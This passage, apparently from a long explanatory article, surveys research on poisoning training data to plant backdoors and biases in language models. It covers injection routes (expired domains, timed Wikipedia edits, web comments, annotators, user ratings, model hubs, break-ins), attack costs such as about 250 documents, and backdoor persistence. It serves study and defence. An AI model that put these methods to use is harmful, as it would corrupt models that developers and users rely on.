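Researchers describe the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. Let D be the clean training data and D_p(δ) the poisoned examples, where δ stands for the attacker's changes to them. Let V be a set of clean test examples. An attacker who wants to lower overall quality solves

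maximise over δ: L(V, θ\*)

subject to θ\* = the θ that minimises L_train(D ∪ D_p(δ), θ)

In the lower line, the developer trains the model as usual on whatever data has arrived. In the upper line, the attacker chooses the poison that makes the trained model perform as badly as possible on V. The attacker can make only certain changes, for instance ones too small for a person to see.

For a targeted attack or a backdoor, the top line becomes

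minimise over δ: L(V, θ\*) + L(V_t, θ\*)

V_t pairs the target inputs, or inputs containing the trigger, with the answers the attacker wants. The attacker also keeps the loss on V low so that the model stays good enough to use.

Finding the most damaging poison exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate set. The formula −εH⁻¹g estimates how the trained weights would change without retraining. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used this kind of calculation on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. They started with a mislabelled image of a handwritten digit, then repeatedly adjusted its pixels in the direction that raised the error most. For example, a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually looked more like a 1.

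In example runs by Biggio and colleagues, adding one altered and mislabeled image to 100 training images raised the classifier's error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling an image without altering it did much less harm. But the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and one image made up about 1% of such a small training set.

The method becomes impractical for large networks. With a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries. Attackers can use approximations that need less computation, or prepare the poison on a smaller model of their own and hope that it also works on the victim's.

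Attackers can also use a fixed pattern instead of an optimised one. BadNets (2017), which introduced backdoors of this kind, added a fixed pattern to a random subset of the training images and gave those images a chosen label. It assumed that the victim had outsourced training to a dishonest company, which controlled the whole process. Others later showed that an attacker who only contributes data can do something similar. A fixed pattern takes little computation, but Cinà and colleagues note that it may be less effective and easier to detect than an optimised one.

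### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The model that estimated a mean had only one weight, so any shift toward the poisoned data made it worse on clean data. A large model can fit both by learning one response to inputs with the trigger and keeping its normal response to the rest. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so it measures only the normal response.

A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and chooses a class by the score's sign. Suppose a stop sign scores −3 and a positive score means "speed limit". If poisoning has raised the weights on the trigger's pixels so that the trigger adds 5, a stop sign with the trigger scores +2 and the classifier labels it "speed limit". Without the trigger, the score stays close to −3, as long as clean images vary little in those pixels.

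In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed such classifiers mathematically, assuming that the trigger barely overlaps with the pattern that distinguishes the two classes. This is usually true of high-dimensional data, because the typical overlap between two random directions in *p* dimensions is about 1/√p. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 0.02.

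For the squared loss, the most damaging trigger provably lies in the direction in which the clean data varies least. This fits the curvature formula. If clean images hardly vary in some direction, changing the weights in that direction hardly affects the clean loss, so the clean data does little to limit how far the poison moves them.

They also varied the strength α of the trigger in the training images, while keeping it fixed in the test images. At α = 0 there is no trigger, and the poison is ordinary label flipping, which lowers accuracy on clean images. As α grows, the classifier can tell the poisoned images apart more easily and accuracy on clean images recovers. The effect of the test trigger on the score is roughly proportional to

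α / (B + Cα²)

where B and C are positive constants. It rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C), and then falls, because a very strong training trigger needs only a small weight to produce the label the attacker wants. An attacker who makes the training trigger too strong therefore weakens the backdoor. Flynn and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, after poisoning 5% of its training images, although their proofs don't cover networks of that kind.

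A backdoor can raise a model's test score if the developer sets aside part of a poisoned dataset as the test set. Any test examples that contain the trigger have the attacker's labels, so the backdoor's answers are marked correct.

### A learned change compared with a flipped bit

Unlike a flip in the top exponent bit, which leaves one enormous weight, poisoning rarely leaves a single absurd value for an inspector to find. Each training step adjusts nearly all the weights, and the shift −εH⁻¹g generally has some component in every one of them. The change may be larger in some weights than in others, and some attackers choose triggers that strongly activate particular neurons.

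An inspector can find a flipped bit by comparing a model's weights with the developer's original file. This doesn't work for poisoned training data, because the original file already contains the effects of the poison. The inspector would need a version of the model trained on clean data, which doesn't exist.

Reloading the model removes a bit flip, but a backdoor is copied with the checkpoint and may survive further training. Developers who adapt a downloaded model sometimes train only its last layers, which leaves a backdoor in the earlier layers untouched. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack called LatentBackdoor, which uses a trigger chosen to work even after the victim retrains the last layers on clean data.

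To remove the poison's effects, the developer can delete the poisoned documents and retrain from an earlier clean checkpoint, if there is one, or from the beginning. Further training on clean data takes less compute, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily test whether it has worked.

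## How poisoned data gets into a training set

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poison already in the training data, but a real attacker first has to get it there. Anyone can put text on a public web page, but most of that text never ends up in a training set. Someone who works on the training data, or who breaks into the system that stores it, needs far fewer attempts.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

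By 2023, hundreds of papers had covered what poisoned data does to a model, but few had covered how an attacker would get it into a large dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) described two ways that would have worked on datasets then in use.

One way to poison a training set is to buy expired domains. LAION-400M is a list of captions and web addresses for about 400 million images, which users download themselves. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list can replace the images at those addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

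At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains for no more than $60 a year. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, researchers bought expired domains listed in ten of them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only an error message.

They also tested whether so few images would matter, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered copy. The model gave 60% of the targets the wrong label they had chosen. In a similar test, a safety filter flagged 90% of the harmless target pictures as unsafe.

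The other method relies on timing. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and developers usually train on those. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but if a bad edit is live when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article.

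Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits and expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker below these rates.

The keepers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, responded by providing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download tool can now discard images that don't match their hashes. This check is optional because even resizing an image changes its hash, so the tool also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

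For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the random order would protect roughly 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles from a single badly timed edit. It is unclear whether Wikipedia adopted the idea.

Hashes don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the publishers first collected it. They are also little use for Common Crawl, the main source of text for many language models, because it stores the pages themselves. Buying a domain later doesn't change an old crawl, so the attacker has to get poisoned text onto a page before the crawler visits.

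### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker can do this without owning a website, by posting comments on many sites automatically. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would reach a training set. They split the route into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

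Each probability applies only to pages that passed the step before.

To estimate how many web pages an attacker could inject text into, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection for signs of a comment section and found one on 3.4% of them.

Researchers replaced the real comments in saved copies of web pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged about 38 words. They then ran the pages through a program that extracts the main text and drops menus and other clutter, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

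About 5.5% of the pages had extracted text that passed the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. The English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that remained.

The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its results section reports 0.13%, which is what the three steps multiply to.

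To get *n* poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker has to try about *n*/0.0013 pages. In the experiment mentioned earlier, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, which would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skips such pages would need to place only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)).

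This number may be too low, because a page with a comment section may not accept comments from strangers. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker can't post on the rest, the probability of inclusion falls to about 0.03%, and the attacker has to search some 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. Spam filters and moderators would raise the number of pages further, but a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether the site has them.

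The researchers never posted comments on a real site, since that could have harmed its users. On their own installations of the blogging software WordPress, they confirmed that comments posted by a program appear in the text a crawler would save. Their sample consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already visited, but the next crawl could miss a page with a new comment on it.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share.

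The wording of the comments seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Using a language model to revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve the pass rate. The filters assess whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through probably depends mostly on the article above it.

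### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying ads fails as a way to get text into Common Crawl data, even though anyone can buy space on other people's pages through an automated ad network. They examined more than a million ad slots in the data and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the ad loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

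They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ads now appeared, but usually inside a separate frame that hides its content from the surrounding page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. The test left out sponsored articles and ads that a site's owner places by hand, which may well end up in the page's text.

Some developers add a step after filtering, in which a language model rewrites web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to four kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter:

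| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed the crude poison almost completely. In the third case, the harmful answer survived in 70% of documents, but without its trigger it can't create a backdoor in the model. False claims in ordinary prose mostly survived rewriting, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. Claims like these also shifted the preferences of small models the researchers trained.

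### Text that site owners serve to crawlers

Some site owners object to AI training and deliberately feed crawlers bad text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of the tools these owners use. Their work provides evidence from the real web, which Graf and colleagues' simulation could not. Some of the tools are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies anyone who has a website with text and code that look normal but contain errors.

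Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three tarpit sites in the first half of 2026. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one tarpit page among more than 443 million documents. Planted text can therefore reach a released dataset, though one page is very little. The three sites belonged to the developers of the tarpit tools, and the researchers didn't train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown.

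Researchers ran the output of data-poisoning tools, including Poison Fountain, through several public filtering pipelines. About two thirds of the Poison Fountain code samples they checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, so someone would have to upload the bad code there first.

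Poison Fountain's prose survived filtering less often, at rates from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the pipeline. But the filters rejected it mostly because it looked like technical documentation, and they rejected genuine documentation even more often. In another test, changing only the punctuation of meaningless text raised its survival rate in one pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check whether a text looks like good writing or working code, but they cannot check whether it is true.

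### What is known about closed laboratories

All these survival rates come from open pipelines, whose developers publish their filters. The large closed laboratories may crawl different pages, visit them more or less often, and filter them differently. Zhang and colleagues note that commercial crawlers, including those of AI companies, do not publish what they fetch or store.

The estimate for comments could therefore be far off for a closed model, in either direction. If a laboratory's filters passed a tenth as many pages as Dolma 3's, the attacker would have to try 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. If the laboratory removed all comments before filtering, the attack would fail regardless of how many pages the attacker tried. Secrecy gives closed laboratories some protection, because attackers have to guess how the pipeline works and can't rehearse against it as they can with an open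 one, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how well the filters work.

### Hired annotators

An attacker who gets hired to produce post-training data doesn't have to get past a web crawler.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common training method in which annotators choose the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can mark the worse answer as better but can't change the answers.

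This limits the attacker to the answers on offer. The effect is also hard to predict because each choice influences the model only indirectly, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). However, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier successful attack, RankPoison, in which flipped choices made a model's answers noticeably longer with little other harm to its behaviour.

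Many annotators now do more than compare answers. A feature on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) follows a worker at Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The worker joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Someone in that job can put chosen text directly into the training data, which is more access than the label-flipping studies assume.

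Attackers face some barriers. The worker had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software, and other staff reviewed the finished work. Managers called the customer only "the client", so she didn't know whose model she was training. That would make it harder to target a particular company, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who didn't care which model they damaged.

These checks do catch some people. OpenAI uses thousands of contractors to improve its models, and *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. They broke the rules but were not poisoning the data, and a carefully chosen wrong judgement may be harder to spot than chatbot text.

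### Feedback from ordinary users

Chatbot companies also collect ratings from their users, and some periodically train on them, so an attacker needs only an account to poison the data. Training on user ratings still seems safer than hiring annotators, because users can't write the model's answers.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around that limit. The attacker phrases requests so that the model gives a false answer some of the time, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. This works well only when the model gives both true and false answers, because a false answer that never appears can't be rewarded, and rewarding one that always appears changes little.

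The researchers first added false examples directly to the feedback data to see how much this kind of training could change a model. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, a model with 7 billion weights chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. These figures are an upper limit, because a real user can't add examples directly to the feedback data. Hillel and colleagues report that an attacker who could only write prompts and rate responses could also plant false facts and insecure coding habits with a few hundred interactions.

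The poison made up 10% of the feedback in that first test. At a company with millions of users, one person's ratings would be a much smaller share, unless the company trains separately on feedback about some narrow subject. Companies can also discard suspicious ratings, and they have reason to do so even without a deliberate poisoner. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found real users praising a chatbot to coax it into harmful tasks. Training on that praise without checking it would reward the model for giving in.

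### Shared datasets and models

Developers often start from someone else's dataset, and they inherit any poisoned data in it. Anyone who trains on the affected part of FineWeb gets the tarpit page too. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image datasets whole and instead use them as a source for smaller ones. A poisoned picture can therefore spread to datasets whose makers never dealt with the original website.

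An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset or checkpoint on a model hub, a site where developers share them. This requires only an account and a way to persuade people to use the upload. Altering a popular model already on the hub requires control of its owner's account, but the attacker then benefits from the owner's reputation.

The possible reach is large. Meta reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who downloads such a model can change it and publish the new version with little oversight.

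Attackers have already used model hubs to spread ordinary malware. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson describe more than 100 models on Hugging Face that contained code meant to give an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Some model file formats can run such code as soon as someone opens the file. A scanner can search for this code, but that won't detect a backdoor in the model's weights, because the backdoor contains no code.

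### Break-ins to training systems

The most direct route is to break into the system where a company stores its data and trains its models. Hawkins and Thompson, who test clients' security for IBM's X-Force Red team, showed how someone with a stolen account could add to or change a training dataset. The attacker might find a password on a shared drive or a key in public code, or might phish an employee.

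Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, described seven more scenarios that the team had carried out for clients. None required a flaw in the AI software. In one, a data scientist had left the password for the company's model-tracking server in a notebook, a document that mixes code and results. In another, a stolen access token let the attacker edit a script in the company's code store. The training system then fetched the new version and ran it.

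The access an attacker needs depends on the goal. On Amazon's SageMaker platform, permission to read files was enough to copy a model. Replacing a model required permission to write to the storage behind it, and taking over a machine through its start-up settings required administrator rights on the platform. Hawkins uses "model poisoning" to mean replacing a model file with one that runs the attacker's code. He didn't retrain a model on bad data, but an attacker with write access to the training files could also change those.

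An intruder who can change the stored training data can add poison after curation, when no filter will remove it. Getting 250 documents into the dataset then takes only 250 insertions, rather than comments on thousands of websites. But the intruder leaves more evidence. The storage system can record which account changed which file, and a company that keeps hashes of its approved data can detect the change before training.

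## How many poisoned documents are needed

Researchers used to assume that an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data. That would make larger models safer, because developers train them on more text and a fixed amount of poison would be a smaller share of it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) accordingly measured its attacks by the percentage of training data poisoned. One of its backdoors, which made a model write gibberish, survived post-training with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.

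Even 0.001% of a modern model's training data is a lot of text. JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, so 0.001% is 207 million tokens, or about 123,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. At a poison rate of 0.1%, which earlier experiments often used, the attacker would need more than 12 million documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in their experiments, regardless of how much clean text the model trained on.

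### The experiment with 250 documents

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard dataset for each size had about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using a fixed amount of computation efficiently. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data, and they trained every version three times.

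Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that researchers can measure this behaviour during pretraining or as soon as it ends. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

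To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so gibberish has a high perplexity. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, no model learned the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

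Anthropic's charts also show when the backdoor appeared. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes started to produce gibberish after 20% to 25% of training, when they had trained on 100 to 125 of the documents. In the runs with 250, the two largest models started at 55% to 60%, or after about 140 to 150 documents. The smallest model needed nearly 190 and ended with the smallest rise, so it was, if anything, harder to poison than the large ones. The runs with 100 documents may have failed because training ended before the models had trained on enough of them.

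Larger models learn more from each example, which could have made up for the greater dilution of the poisoned documents. The extra runs on half and twice the usual amount of text help rule this out, because they changed the amount of clean data without changing the model, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. But these runs covered only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

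A plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Damage to a model's overall quality is different because clean and poisoned text push the same predictions in different directions, so Halder and colleagues modelled that damage in terms of the share of poisoned text.

### How the poison is spread through training

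Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had published copies saved at many points in its training, and the researchers could continue training from any of them. In these tests, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a more specific change than switching to gibberish, and the researchers could express the result as an attack success rate.

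Training programs process examples in batches, here of 1,024, and adjust the model's weights after each batch. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every batch, every second batch or every fifth). The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but when each one contained a higher share of poison, the attack took more poisoned examples to succeed.

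Their tentative explanation is that a model needs a certain number of weight updates from batches containing poisoned examples. If it needs five, those batches contain about 500 poisoned examples when 10% of each batch is poisoned, and about 2,600 when 50% is, most of which are wasted. An attacker who plants text on the web would avoid this waste, since 250 documents scattered over a long training run would nearly all land in different batches.

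They also tested whether it matters when in training a model sees the poison. They took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from just before the end, and trained each on ten batches of pure poison. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, even though the last copy had seen four times as much clean text as the first. All three copies used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. With Pythia's original learning rates, the results were similar but noisier for the earliest copy.

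Four batches of pure poison contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250, so the number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is mixed in. Across these results, the amount of clean data makes little difference.

### Fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. The model still refused requests without the trigger, and it mostly refused those with a similar phrase in its place.

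The researchers got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, although it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

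The researchers looked for a formula that fitted the results. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo they found

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(*b*^*k*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset, *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *b* is about 0.9. Solving for *k* at a success rate of *s* gives

*k* = ln[ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/*s*)] / ln(1/*b*)

Dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on *k*. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises *k* by only about 17%. The formula for the Pythia tests did not include dataset size at all. These formulas are a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets because they only describe the data, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

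Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested more directly whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times to plant a backdoor that would make it misuse a software tool, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a run as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up 49% of the data. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, success depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

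Clean data did make the model less likely to misbehave without the trigger. In 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the model misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 successful runs where they did. An attacker therefore benefits from having enough clean data, because a model that misbehaves without the trigger is easy to catch.

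### Whether the backdoor lasts

In the Pythia tests, the backdoor faded slowly once the poison stopped and training continued on clean text. Three ways of mixing in the poison had all brought the attack's success rate close to 100%, but the resulting backdoors faded at different speeds. Souly and colleagues did not think three cases were enough to explain why. In a related test, phrases resembling the trigger at first sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this soon became rare. Poison added early in training might therefore be harder to notice later.

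When Llama was fine-tuned on all the poisoned examples first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Putting the poisoned examples last worked well with 100 or more of them, but failed if the learning rate had dropped close to zero by then.

The researchers also imitated the training that developers use to make a model behave well, by showing the poisoned models questions in German with answers in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero on Pythia. This was an easy test for the defender because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, whereas a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

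Other evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training is mixed. The gibberish backdoor in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* survived ordinary post-training, but Souly and colleagues report that the same study's backdoors for making models comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their own 72 models, so the result for 250 documents applies to models fresh from pretraining, which few people use directly.

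### Harder behaviours and larger models

Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, since the model only has to stop making sense. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder one, a backdoor that makes the model run a harmful command. They poisoned the models' pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts where at least one attempt succeeded.

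With 250 poisoned documents, the rate was 0.0% for every model tested, from 600 million to 4 billion weights. With 2,500 documents, it was never higher than 1.4%. With 50,000, it reached 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion weights but stayed below 1% in a smaller and a larger one. Each result comes from only one trained model, so some of the variation is probably chance.

The document counts are hard to compare directly with those of Souly and colleagues because the documents differed in length. The stated poison rates imply documents of only about 200 tokens here, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250. It is fairer to compare Souly's 250 documents with the 2,500 shorter ones, which contained about 500,000 tokens, but that attack also failed almost every time. The behaviour was harder to learn and also had to survive post-training, and the experiment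 can't separate these two causes.

The number of poisoned documents is also an incomplete measure of an attacker's work, because documents can vary in length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training data can simply make the page longer. In its view, the main obstacle for attackers has been getting text into the training data, more than the exact number of documents.

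No published study appears to have tested the 250-document result in pretraining above 13 billion weights. The largest models are far bigger and train on much more text. In JoyAI-LLM Flash's 20.7 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000002%, roughly one-eightieth of the smallest share at which Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked. There is no sign in the results up to 13 billion weights that dilution will eventually protect a model, but Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviours.

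If this pattern does continue, larger datasets would not raise the estimate of about 190,000 web pages that an attacker would have to try in order to place 250 comments. Reaching that many pages might even become easier, because a larger crawl includes more pages where an attacker can leave text.

### Biased preferences

An attacker who wants to change a model's opinions for all its users needs no trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of attack with comment-like texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft manufacturer over another. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight, with 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens poisoned. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to two versions of the same statement, with the companies' names swapped.

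Clean models preferred the attacker's company in 52% to 55% of cases. Poisoning raised this share at every model size and poison rate. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the increase was about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model, but at 0.001% the increase grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2.

This growth may seem to show that larger models are easier to bias, but at a fixed rate, a model that trains on more text also sees more poison. Graf and colleagues did not hold the amount of poison constant. Their results do allow a rough comparison, though, between models that saw similar amounts at poison rates ten times apart:

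| Weights | Poison rate (tokens) | Approximate poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 |
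| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the increases are close, as expected if the amount of poisoned data matters more than its share of the training data. In the second pair, the model with the higher poisoning rate had a clearly larger increase, so the share may still have some effect.

Most of the bias disappeared when Graf and colleagues next trained the models on clean examples of instructions and good answers. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The remaining increases in those two models were 0.9 and 2.6 points, which could be chance because there were only 20 test statements for each pair of companies.

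It isn't clear that larger models generally recover from poisoning more easily. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived post-training more often in larger models. One possible reason is that instruction training includes many ordinary questions and opinions, which could correct a general bias, but no examples with the trigger.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that do almost nothing alone but create a backdoor when combined with clean ones.

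In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these examples, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

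Longer training was not the cause, because training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones produced at most 4% German.

The effect also occurs when the habit is not passed on through numbers. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. With 600 of them, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the named user sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%. They also found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits.

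According to Clarke and colleagues, a model trained only on poisoned examples can't tell the trigger from the task. The trigger (the name) and the task (continuing number lists) always occur together in those examples, so training can link the hidden habit to either. It tends to link the habit to the task, which is more prominent, so the habit doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples show the same task without the habit, which makes the name a better predictor of the habit.

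They put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the habit that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. At the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is about 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (*q* = 1) raises *L* to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03.

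The experiments broadly agree with the formula about when the effect occurs:

- **The trigger has to be missing from the clean data.** When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.
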